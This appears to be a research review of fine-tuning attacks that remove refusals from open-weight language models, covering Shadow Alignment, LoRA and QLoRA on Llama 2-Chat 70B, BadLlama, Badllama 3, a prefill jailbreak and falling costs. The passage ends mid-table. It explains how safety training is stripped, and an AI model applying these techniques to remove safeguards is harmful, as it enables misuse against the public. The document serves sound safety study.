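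No model in the October 2023 study had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger models, with more capacity and perhaps more robust training, might still have been harder to alter. Lermen and colleagues' result on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat made this less likely within the month, and more recent tests give no reason to expect it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine different ways. For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than a tenth of its original value.

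In early trials on larger models, the same team trained LoRA adapters on only 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. These are the best results from 30 or 40 attempts per model with different training settings, so they show what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than what to expect from a first try.

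### Why the authors still favoured open release

Yang and colleagues write that they "advocate open-sourcing LLMs" and want to protect such models from misuse. They acknowledge that publishing their method carries a notable risk, but argue that malicious users might otherwise exploit the weakness in secret and may already have been doing so.

"Shadow Alignment" recommends three protections: filtering harmful text out of the training data, safety training designed with this kind of attack in mind, and "self-destructing" models that stop working properly if someone trains them toward harm. The paper tests none of these, and later attempts to build them have had mixed results.

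The paper attracted less attention than the one by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an Interconnects newsletter essay published soon after, guesses that this was because the team hadn't attacked a model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service or released a benchmark. Yang and colleagues later added ChatGPT-3.5 to a version they presented at a 2024 workshop, bringing the total to nine models from six organisations. The essay treats the near-simultaneous papers as good confirmation of each other. It also supports releasing weights, but while Yang's team asked for stronger safeguards, it argues that safety training in downloadable weights protects the developer from liability and does little against malicious use, and that it no longer matters much whether open models have it.

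## Low-rank adapters and the removal of refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B

Yang and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware for a larger model. Training every weight in Llama 2-Chat 70B ordinarily takes roughly a terabyte of GPU memory, and the eight GPUs in their machine had 640 gigabytes in total. Later in October 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from the 70B model on a single GPU. They used two techniques that other researchers had already published for ordinary use. LoRA trains a small addition to a model without changing the model's own weights, and quantization stores those weights in less memory.

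### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The model multiplies a list of numbers $x$, which represents a piece of text, by a matrix $W$ and passes the output $h = Wx$ to the next step of the calculation. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ has as many entries as $W$.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than its size suggests. They therefore kept $W$ fixed and wrote the change as the product of two thin matrices:

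$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The number $r$ is the rank. Whoever runs the training picks it in advance and keeps it far below $d$ and $k$. $W$ is "frozen", meaning that the training program uses it in every calculation but updates only $A$ and $B$. (Software usually also multiplies $BA$ by a constant, which makes no difference to the idea.)

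A tiny case shows what the rank limits. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The original output $Wx$ is $(3, 1)$. $A$ reduces $x$ to the single number $2 - 1 = 1$, and $B$ expands it to $(0, 0.5)$, so the new output is $(3, 1.5)$. A rank-1 adapter can only measure one feature of the input and add a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to it. An adapter of rank $r$ does this for $r$ features at once, each with its own pattern.

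Adapters save the most weights when the matrix is large. A square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has $8{,}192^2$, or about 67.1 million, weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each have $8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ weights, for a total of 262,144, or 0.39% of the original. Rank 16 is only an example, since Lermen and colleagues didn't publish the rank they used. At rank 4,096, the adapter would have as many weights as the matrix. In practice, useful ranks seem to be tiny. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, whose matrices allow ranks of up to 12,288.

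### Why B starts at zero

Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model's outputs at the start of training are exactly those of the original model. If both started with random numbers, $BA$ would add noise to every matrix it was attached to and damage the model before training began.

Starting both at zero would fail for a different reason. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the output. The gradients for the two thin matrices are

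$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^\top g\,x^\top$$

If $A$ and $B$ both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. When only $B$ starts at zero, $B$ changes on the first step, and $A$ begins to change once $B$ is nonzero.

The roles could be swapped, with $A$ at zero and $B$ random. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, tried both and found that starting with $B$ at zero gave better results on average. They argue that this choice allows larger training steps without instability.

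### Adapters compared with full-parameter fine-tuning

Fitting the whole change into $BA$ reduces what the model learns on ordinary tasks only slightly, if at all. Hu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model, on eight tests of language understanding. It averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million adapter weights, compared with 86.4 in earlier work that trained all the weights.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that wants to make fine-tuning more widely available, gives a fuller answer in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Its experiments covered Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter could store.

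Adapters also reduce computation, though by a smaller proportion than memory. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, full-parameter training needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to work out how $W$ should change. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for the two thin matrices. In the example above, LoRA needs 135.0 million multiplications per token, 67% of the 201.3 million needed for full-parameter training.

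The best comparison of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning for removing refusals comes from the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues attacked. Among the attacks that largely preserved a model's general ability, the most harmful one for each model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full-parameter fine-tuning. So an attacker who can't afford to train the whole model can use LoRA to remove refusals almost as effectively.

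Two models can score similarly and still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices altered by each method and found that the changes had very different structures. The shadow alignment models and the 70B model both stopped refusing, but their weights may have changed in different ways, which is a reason for caution about treating them as equivalent.

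### Memory for 70 billion weights

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives a figure of 16 bytes of memory per weight for full-parameter training with Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure. For 70 billion weights, that comes to 1.12 trillion bytes, or 1,120 GB.

| What the program keeps in memory | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights |
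|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a somewhat lower estimate of more than 780 gigabytes for ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model. That is 12 bytes per weight, which matches the table without the more precise copy. At that rate, 70 billion weights would need 840 gigabytes, so "roughly a terabyte" fits both estimates.

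LoRA removes most of this memory use. The program still needs the working copy of the frozen weights, but it needs the items in the other four rows only for the adapter. If the adapters amount to 0.39% of the model, as in the example, they have 273 million trainable weights, which take up 4.4 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The total falls from 1,120 gigabytes to about 144, plus some working space for intermediate results.

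But 144 gigabytes is still too much for one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Nearly all of it is the frozen model, so making the adapter smaller would hardly help. In Dettmers and colleagues' measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter weights took 26 megabytes, while the model, even after compression, took 5,048 megabytes.

### Quantization and QLoRA

Quantization means storing numbers less precisely. Each weight normally takes 16 bits, so 70 billion of them need 140 gigabytes. At 8 bits they need 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they need 35.

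An 8-bit whole number can take values from −127 to 127, so the program stretches the weights to fill that range and rounds them:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(c\,w), \qquad c = \frac{127}{\max |w|}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $q$ is the whole number the program stores in its place, and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. To use the weight, the program computes $q/c$. For a group containing 0.40, −0.10 and 0.03, $c$ is 317.5, the stored values are 127, −32 and 10, and the recovered weights are 0.40, −0.101 and 0.031. With 4 bits and a range from −7 to 7, the recovered weights are 0.40, −0.114 and 0.057, so the smallest nearly doubles.

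One very large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If the group also contained 4.0, the 4-bit version would round −0.10 and 0.03 to zero. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) solved a related problem at 8 bits by handling the few extreme values separately at 16 bits. This allowed models of up to 175 billion parameters to run in half the memory with no loss of performance.

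Running a compressed model is easier than training one. Each training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between two neighbouring stored values, so rounding would erase most steps. QLoRA (Dettmers et al., 2023) avoids this by freezing the compressed weights and training an adapter kept at 16 bits, which can record small changes. When the program needs a compressed matrix, it expands the stored values back to 16 bits, does the multiplication, and sends the error signal through the frozen matrix to the adapter.

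That paper also made 4-bit storage more accurate. Most trained weights cluster around zero, so the team placed the 16 available values closer together there. They divided the weights into groups of 64, each with its own constant $c$, so that an extreme weight would reduce precision only within its own group. The constants add about half a bit per weight. Compressing them cut this to 0.127 bits, which saves more than 3 gigabytes for 70 billion weights.

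With these techniques, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model took less than 48 gigabytes of memory. In tests on several models, Dettmers and colleagues found no loss compared with ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. They published the paper and software in May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2, so anyone could already download a tool for retraining the 70B model on one GPU when it came out. They built the tool to make fine-tuning more accessible, and the method does not depend on what the training examples contain.

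### An adapter as a separate file

Full-parameter fine-tuning produces a new model as large as the original, while LoRA produces only $A$ and $B$ for each matrix it adapts. For GPT-3, this allowed Hu and colleagues to save 35 megabytes for each customised version instead of 350 gigabytes. A hundred versions would take 354 gigabytes, including the 350-gigabyte model they share, instead of 35 terabytes.

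The user can add $BA$ to $W$ once and store the sum, and the altered model then runs as fast as the original. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original. The user can also keep the adapter separate and have a program attach it when loading the model. As Thinking Machines note, one server can hold a single model with many adapters in memory and use different adapters for different requests. These options are convenient for a company that wants a legal assistant and a coding assistant from the same model.

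An adapter that removes refusals is just as convenient. Lermen and colleagues compare adapters to plug-ins, which people download and add to software they already have. Volkov, in the follow-up on Llama 3, writes that such a file is under 100 megabytes and that anyone could attach it to their own copy of the model. The training then has to happen only once, and the people who attach the file need no training data or skill in fine-tuning.

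Anyone using an adapter still needs a copy of the model it was trained on, because the adapter records changes to that model's weights and is useless with others. They also need enough memory to run the model, which for a 70B model is at least 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. An ordinary home computer in 2023 didn't have a graphics card with that much memory.

### The experiment on the 70B model

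Simon Lermen worked on the study without an institutional affiliation, and Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish were at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. They chose Llama 2-Chat 70B because it was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They also altered the 7B and 13B versions in the same way.

For the Llama models, Lermen and colleagues stored the frozen weights at 8 bits and trained adapters on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. A language model wrote this data. The training was ordinary fine-tuning, with no reward model. They call the method LoRA, though they note that many people would call it QLoRA. Training needed 70 to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory, which matches the estimate above of 70 for the weights, a few for the adapter and the rest for working space.

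The team reports a cost of less than $200 for renting the GPU and generating the data. Gade and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 family cost about $5 million, at least 25,000 times as much. The paper doesn't split the $200 between data and computing or state how many trial runs came before the successful one. The team also thanks the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, for the use of its computing cluster. The $200 figure is probably best read as the cost of repeating the successful run, excluding the researchers' time.

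Lermen and colleagues don't give the size of their training set, but Volkov, who later reused it, puts it at about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, fifty times as many as Yang and colleagues used. Thinking Machines cite research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that training text contains roughly 1 bit of information per token. If each pair ran to 500 tokens, a generous guess, the whole set would contain 2.5 million bits. Five rank-16 adapters of the size in the earlier example could hold that, and a 70B model has enough weights for about a thousand matrices of the size adapted in that example. Adapter capacity was therefore unlikely to be an obstacle.

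### Refusals and general ability afterwards

On AdvBench, a repetitive list of 520 harmful instructions, the altered 70B model refused five requests, or just under 1%, while the original refused almost all of them. On RefusalBench, the team's own list of 783 requests, the altered model refused 5 and the original refused 744, by the revised count. The altered model refused no more than two requests in any category, so the safety training did not clearly survive in any one subject.

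Including the 103 copyright requests raises the altered model's refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, or about 17 refusals in 886 requests. Roughly 12 of the 17 must come from the copyright category, where the model refused more than one request in ten. The team had left copyright out of the training data and added the category to the test only after the fine-tuning. This implies that the training data did cover the seven main categories, so the 0.6% rate applies to subjects the model had been fine-tuned on.

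The loss of refusals probably spread beyond the training subjects, but the evidence is weak. Lermen and colleagues present the copyright result as a sign of this spread, but they count the original 70B model's refusals only in the seven main categories. Many of the copyright requests are fairly harmless, so the original might have answered a good number of them anyway. AdvBench is the better check because another group wrote it, though its themes overlap with the training subjects too.

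Fine-tuning did not seem to harm general ability. The 70B model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The paper describes the fine-tuned model as slightly outperforming the original, but differences this small are better read as no change. The smaller models' scores also stayed about the same.

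Both are multiple-choice tests, and Dettmers and colleagues had warned, in connection with QLoRA, that a strong MMLU score doesn't imply a good chatbot. Volkov's later experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. Volkov fine-tuned Llama 3 with QLoRA on Palisade's own data, including the set from the 70B study, and used a shortened test of multi-step grade-school mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.0% to 67.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 91.6% to 87.0%, while their MMLU scores changed by two points or less. The shortened tests use few questions, so chance may account for part of the fall. But mathematics was also the only test on which Yang and colleagues' models consistently got worse, and Lermen and colleagues didn't report a similar test.

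### Comparison with a simple jailbreak

Someone who holds the weights can get past refusals without any training, because they control the whole prompt. They can remove the system prompt or write the first words of the model's answer themselves. If either method works well enough, fine-tuning adds little.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on AdvBench with an empty system prompt and a short phrase after each request that suggested the start of a compliant answer. The revised paper reports that the original Llama 2-Chat models refused 35% to 55% of these prompts, slightly more than the paper's first version reported. The altered 7B and 70B models refused none of them.

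The jailbreak alone, which costs nothing, got answers to roughly half of the requests, and fine-tuning got answers to most of the rest. The difference matters in practice because an attacker who relies on the jailbreak must keep rewording requests, while the fine-tuned model answers plainly worded ones. The two methods also seem to combine, since the jailbreak removed the last five refusals from the 70B model.

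The jailbreak is a weak baseline, though, because the team tried only a single simple one, and stronger ones existed, including automatically generated ones. A determined person might have got the original model to comply well over half the time without any training. On the other hand, the team counted refusals by phrase matching, which treats the empty answers that Souly and colleagues found in jailbroken models as successes. If the original model gave such answers here, its 45% to 65% compliance overstates how well the jailbreak worked. The team would have needed to grade both sets of answers to find out.

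### A replication on Mixtral

The revised paper of May 2024 adds Mixtral, a model from a different developer, the French company Mistral. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several blocks of weights and each token passes through only some of them. Its refusals could in principle have been harder to remove if they depended on how the model chooses among these blocks.

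Lermen and colleagues report that fine-tuning also sharply reduced Mixtral's refusals, this time with the frozen weights stored at 4 bits. MMLU fell from 0.683 to 0.676 and HellaSwag from 0.859 to 0.853. These losses are under one percentage point, but both scores had risen for Llama 2-Chat 70B, which fits the view that the small gains on that model were noise. Volkov describes the Mixtral run as taking tens of minutes, and its low cost was part of a wider fall in price after the 2023 studies.

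The replication makes it less likely that the result depended on something peculiar to Meta's safety training. It also shows that the method works with 4-bit storage, which needs half the memory of 8-bit storage. But the two models' refusal rates aren't directly comparable. Mixtral's refusals are worded differently, so the team searched for 23 phrases instead of the 11 used for Llama. The longer list includes "I cannot" on its own, which would catch many refusals that the Llama list could miss.

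### What the authors withheld

Lermen and colleagues considered two ways their study could cause harm. Someone might get hold of their altered model and misuse it, so they kept the weights private and took standard security precautions against theft. Someone might also copy the work and misuse the resulting model, so they published neither the training data nor the exact method.

Keeping the weights private was probably more effective than withholding the data. Only a finished adapter would have helped people with no relevant skills, and nobody could have recalled the small file once it was online. The data was easier to replace. LoRA and QLoRA were public, with working software, and Yang and colleagues had already shown that a hundred examples written by language models were enough to remove refusals from smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat. A competent engineer could have assembled the rest.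 The missing details would mainly have slowed down people without that experience, who are perhaps also the most likely to act on impulse.

Because of this caution, nobody outside the group can rerun the experiment. The training and test data may also overlap, since the same team wrote RefusalBench and commissioned the training data, on the same seven subjects, with language models generating text for both. If some test requests closely resembled training examples, the 0.6% refusal rate would partly reflect memorization. A reader with both files could check this in minutes, but the training data isn't available.

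The $200 figure is equally hard to verify without the training settings or the number of attempts. Outsiders also can't rerun the altered and unaltered models under identical conditions to find out why the unaltered model's refusal count changed between the two versions of the paper. Volkov's experiment doesn't provide independent verification, because it reused the withheld data, which was still private in July 2024, and came from Palisade, where two of the three original authors worked.

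The broader conclusion is much easier to test because it doesn't depend on this data. Hossain and colleagues used public code and other people's training examples for their LoRA attack on Llama 3 70B, so it is good independent evidence that adapters can remove refusals from a model of this size, and it makes the 2023 result believable. It can't confirm the exact refusal counts or the cost. Lermen and colleagues could have had those figures checked without publishing anything dangerous, for example by letting an outside group test the altered model and inspect the data in confidence, but they don't report doing so.

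## BadLlama and the falling cost of removal

The altered 13B model came out of an earlier, less successful experiment. Pranav Gade spent the summer of 2023 in a research training programme, mentored by Jeffrey Ladish, looking for a cheap way to undo a model's safety training. *unRLHF*, a blog post of 12 October (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), describes that first attempt and the model that replaced it, BadLlama, which cost about $160. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A paper on BadLlama, with Charlie Rogers-Smith as a fourth author, followed within weeks.

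### Turning a chat model back into a base model

Gade's first idea was to push a chat model back toward the behaviour of a base model. Gade tested this on Alpaca 7B, an instruction-following model that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's first LLaMA. To pull Alpaca's predictions toward those of a base model, the training used a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another.

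The attempt on Alpaca cost about $50 and worked badly. The outcome depended heavily on the training settings, the quality of the answers varied a lot, and the model often repeated itself. It also behaved like a base model, so users got the best results by writing the opening of a text for it to continue. Alpaca was an easy target because its makers had trained it on example answers without RLHF, so even a clean success would have shown little about Llama 2-Chat.

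Meta then released Llama 2 on 18 July. The team had expected only the chat models and was surprised that Meta released the base models too. Gade's method could at best have recreated a base model, which anyone could now download for free. The team therefore started again from Llama 2-Chat and trained it only to stop refusing, keeping its ability to hold a conversation.

The post also proposes using this kind of training in safety testing. If a model refuses during a test for dangerous abilities, the test may miss an ability that a jailbreak could later bring out. Gade and colleagues call this a "jailbreak overhang" and suggest removing the refusals before testing, which at $160 would cost a developer little. OpenAI later did much the same with gpt-oss.

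### Refusals before and after

The BadLlama paper compares the original Llama 2-Chat 13B with BadLlama and WizardLM-uncensored, which was then the highest-ranked "uncensored" 13B version of Llama 2 on a public leaderboard. The table gives the percentage of the 520 AdvBench requests that each model refused when it had one, two or three attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
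|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03 | 98.84 | 98.65 |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26 | 5.00 | 2.11 |
| BadLlama | 2.11 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

BadLlama refused 11 requests at the first attempt, as many as WizardLM-uncensored refused after three attempts. A user willing to regenerate twice would have noticed little difference between them on this test. Extra attempts hardly changed the original model's refusal count, so its refusals weren't due to chance.

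These counts come from phrase matching. Gade and colleagues thought AdvBench was too repetitive to be worth checking by hand, so they used human evaluators for a blind comparison on RefusalBench instead. BadLlama followed 99.5% of the requests in most categories. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60% to 80%, depending on the category, and the original Llama 2-Chat followed almost none.

The exception was hate speech, where BadLlama followed only 90% of requests. It refused about 14 out of 143, probably most of its refusals on the whole benchmark. The altered 70B model refused no more than two requests in any category. Differences in training data may explain the gap, though the two models also differed in size and training method. Volkov, who later used both datasets, describes the one for the 13B model as about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs and the one for the 70B model as about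 5,000 better ones.

### Helpfulness and general ability

One evaluator also rated the helpfulness of every RefusalBench answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for moderately helpful and 0 for refusals. The original model averaged about 0 and WizardLM-uncensored about 0.5. BadLlama scored between 0.5 and 1, and scored highest in every category.

A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request. BadLlama ranked first overall and in every category except hate speech, although it had come first in that category in the ratings. Each exercise had only one judge, so it's impossible to tell how much the results depend on who was judging.

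The October post gives a less favorable figure. BadLlama answered about 90% of an early version of the benchmark helpfully, compared with about 64% for WizardLM-uncensored. If both figures for BadLlama describe the same model, perhaps one answer in twelve was unhelpful but not counted as a refusal.

General ability fell slightly. BadLlama scored lower than the original on most of eight common benchmarks, by a few percentage points at most according to the post, and a little higher on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Gade and colleagues weren't worried, because they expected to recover the loss by mixing in ordinary training tasks or adding them afterward. That seems likely, but they didn't try it.

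### The objection that the base model was already public

Readers of the post soon pointed out that Meta had published Llama 2's base models, which had no refusals to remove. Anyone could train an unrestricted assistant from a base model on ordinary instructions, and people were already doing so. These readers asked why it mattered that someone could also make one from the chat model.

Gade agreed that it is unsurprising that a base model can be trained to do anything, but said the result is arguably less helpful and less pleasant to talk to. At that point, Gade's evidence was a handful of conversations in which Gade had preferred BadLlama to WizardLM-uncensored, which was trained from the base model. The paper's human ratings were meant to test this impression properly.

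The helpfulness scores are only weak evidence that the starting model affects the quality of the answers, because refusals count as zero. Suppose the answers each model gave averaged 0.7 for helpfulness. A model that answered 70% of requests would score 0.49, and one that answered 98% would score 0.69. That is close to the pattern the paper reports, even though the answers in this example are equally good. The two models were also trained on different data, so even a real difference in quality wouldn't show that the starting model caused it. A fair test would train the base model and the chat model on the same examples, and none of the October 2023 papers did that with a harmful dataset.

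The reply is still plausible, because Meta used more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat to converse well, and someone who starts from the base model has to do without that training or find a substitute.

Gade and the critic also disagreed about what Meta had been trying to do. Gade took Meta's decision to hold back the 34B model as a sign that safety was among its main concerns, and thought it should therefore care that its guardrails can be removed. The critic answered that Meta evidently cared about how the chat models behave when people use them as supplied, since it had also released base models with no guardrails and hadn't tested whether fine-tuning could remove the chat models' guardrails. The critic's reading fits Meta's actions better. BadLlama shows that refusals in a downloadable model can't be counted as protection against deliberate misuse, but on the critic's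 reading it doesn't show that Meta failed at its own aim.

The objection mostly holds for Llama 2, because removing refusals from the chat model only saved a wrongdoer some effort and perhaps gave them a better assistant. It is weaker when a developer releases only the chat version. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss without base models, so removing the refusals is nearly the whole cost of getting an unrestricted model.

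### Which method produced the 13B model

Accounts of how the team trained BadLlama conflict. The paper puts the model's cost at under $200 "even without any Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning techniques", and gives LoRA as its example of one. This implies full-parameter fine-tuning. But Volkov, writing at Palisade a few months later, lists the same paper as a case of QLoRA with 8-bit weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the 70B study as using LoRA and adds that Gade's team did "the same" for the 13B model, which many readers will take to mean that they also used LoRA.

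The confusion probably arose because the group altered the 13B model twice. It counted five altered Llama 2 models: a 7B and a 13B trained without adapters, and a 7B, a 13B and a 70B trained with them. The adapter versions come from the 70B study, in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on 8-bit weights for all three sizes. Volkov's label exactly fits the 13B model from that study, and probably ended up attached to the wrong paper.

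The running time also suggests that the first run trained every weight. Volkov gives "tens of hours" for the 13B model, while a QLoRA run on a 70B model took 45 minutes the following year. Software improved in between, but training every weight would make so large a gap easier to explain. Some doubt remains because the team never published its method. The paper's own account is still the best evidence, since the team that wrote it did the training.

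The distinction affects what hardware an attacker would have needed. Full-parameter training of a 13B model ordinarily takes several data-centre GPUs at once. The claim that one GPU was enough comes from the 70B study, not BadLlama. But an attacker could easily have rented several GPUs for a day, and BadLlama's cost figure already allows for that.

### What the $553,000 and the $200 cover

Gade and colleagues price all computing at $1.50 per GPU hour. Meta used 368,640 GPU hours to pretrain the 13B model, which would cost $552,960 at that rate. $200 buys 133 GPU hours, and the $160 in the post buys 107. Pretraining therefore cost at least 2,700 times as much as removing the refusals.

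Both figures leave a lot out. The larger one covers only the computing for pretraining. It excludes salaries, data collection, failed runs and all of Meta's work after pretraining, including the three stages of safety fine-tuning that Touvron and colleagues describe. At a dollar each, the human comparisons alone would have cost more than the computing for the 13B model, although Meta used them for every model size and for helpfulness as well as safety.

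The paper's $200 figure covers only the training. It excludes Gade's time, Timothée Chauvin's help generating the training data, the failed Alpaca experiment and the contractors who judged the answers. The Center for AI Safety supported the work with its computing cluster, so the hourly rate may be partly notional. If a summer of an engineer's time is worth $20,000, the whole project cost more than a hundred times the reported figure.

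Repeating the training would cost about $160 for someone who already had the data and a working script. Someone starting from nothing would mainly need time, though probably much less than Gade needed, because by late 2023 fine-tuning a chat model was a routine job with free software.

The ratio of 2,700 measures how much an attacker gets for free when a developer releases weights, because removing refusals leaves intact the knowledge and command of language that the model gained in pretraining. It doesn't measure how much cheaper refusals are to remove than to install. To calculate that, we'd need the cost of Meta's safety fine-tuning, which Meta didn't publish.

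Removing refusals could cost even less than $160 in October 2023. Yang and colleagues reported using one GPU hour for the same 13B model, which is $1.50 at Gade's rate. They trained on 100 examples and Gade's team on about 18,000, which is enough to explain why Gade's run took roughly a hundred times as long. The larger dataset may have had some benefit, since BadLlama lost its refusals on a benchmark written by another group, while Yang and colleagues tested their models on questions from the same source as their training data. But the BadLlama team wanted to show that removal was cheap, and it had little reason to reduce the cost further once it was under $200.

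### Badllama 3

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, after more safety work. By July, Volkov had used QLoRA to remove the refusals from the 8B version in five minutes on one A100 GPU, for less than $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Removing them from the 8B version took half an hour on one of the small GPUs that Google Colab provides for free.

The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered with the forbidden behaviour, in per cent, before and after QLoRA training.

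| Category | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 3.6 → 96.4 | 7.1 → 96.4 |
| Cybercrime | 17.9 → 86.6 | 38.8 → 100.0 |
| Harassment and bullying | 0.0 → 96.0 | 8.0 → 100.0 |
| Illegal activities | 3.1 → 95.4 | 6.2 → 96.9 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 → 96.9 | 40.0 → 93.9 |
| General harm | 13.6 → 86.4 | 9.1 → 90.9 |
| Copyright | 27.0 → 17.0 | 33.0 → 32.0 |

Some categories contain few requests. The harassment percentages are all consistent with a set of 25 requests, where one answer changes the result by four percentage points, so the differences between the two model sizes mean little. Copyright is the only category in which the percentage didn't rise, probably because the models had never memorised most of the texts.

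The paper's abstract gives even shorter times, one minute and 30 minutes, which seem to refer to two newer methods that Volkov also tried. One, ReFT, trains small corrections to the model's internal activity and has 10 to 30 times fewer trainable parameters than QLoRA. The other involves no training. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights to remove the difference associated with refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues, who included a version of it in their toolkit, note that it takes less computation than fine-tuning.

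Volkov took the benchmark results for the training-free method from weights that the method's inventors had already altered, and ran the method separately only to estimate the time. The method's success rates were close to QLoRA's in most categories. Volkov writes that the newer methods cut computing time by a factor of three to five. That fits the 8B model, but going from 45 minutes to 30 is a reduction of only a third.

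### How much of the fall was real

Volkov summarises the trend as hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, for models of roughly equal ability. The direction is right, but the figures for 2022 and 2023 are doubtful.

Volkov got the 2022 figure by scaling up the 24 GPU hours that Stanford needed to turn LLaMA 7B into Alpaca, which gives about 223 hours for a 65B model. Alpaca was an ordinary instruction-tuning project from 2023, so the figure doesn't measure refusal removal. The 2023 figure comes from private correspondence about BadLlama 13B, a weaker model than Llama 3 8B, so the drop from 2023 to 2024 doesn't compare models of equal ability. The comparison also omits Yang and colleagues' result of a single GPU hour, which would bring the 2023 figure most of the way down to the 2024 one.

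Fine-tuning time fell from about 107 GPU hours for BadLlama to five minutes for Badllama 3, a factor of nearly 1,300. Volkov credits FlashAttention, a faster way of organising the calculations on a GPU, with a factor of eight. The smaller model accounts for roughly 1.6, and training adapters instead of all the weights for perhaps 1.5. Multiplied together, these explain a factor of about 20. The remaining factor of more than 60 presumably came from other software improvements, fewer passes over the data, and Volkov's effort to minimise the time, which wasn't the earlier team's goal.

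So technical progress between 2023 and 2024 was probably much smaller than the prices suggest. This is not reassuring, because it means that removing refusals was already nearly free in 2023 for a potential misuser who knew how little training it took.

### Costs on newer and larger models

Volkov expected the cost of removing refusals to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025. No later study has repeated the measurement on a model of the same size, but the reported cost for leading open-weight models has risen, mainly because the models are larger.

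*Illusory Safety*, a report FAR.AI published in early 2025, found that fine-tuning could remove the guardrails from DeepSeek-R1 while preserving the quality of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the largest Llama 2. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, has about a trillion. Even at 4 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so an attacker needs at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to load the model.

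Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers from several institutions cut Kimi K2.5's refusal rate from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing. The work took one person about ten hours; the earlier studies don't give working hours. At $50 an hour, ten hours' work would cost as much as the computing, and for smaller models labour must be nearly the whole expense.

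The highest recent figure is about $1,200, for removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. It comes from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of the model.

| Year | Model | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
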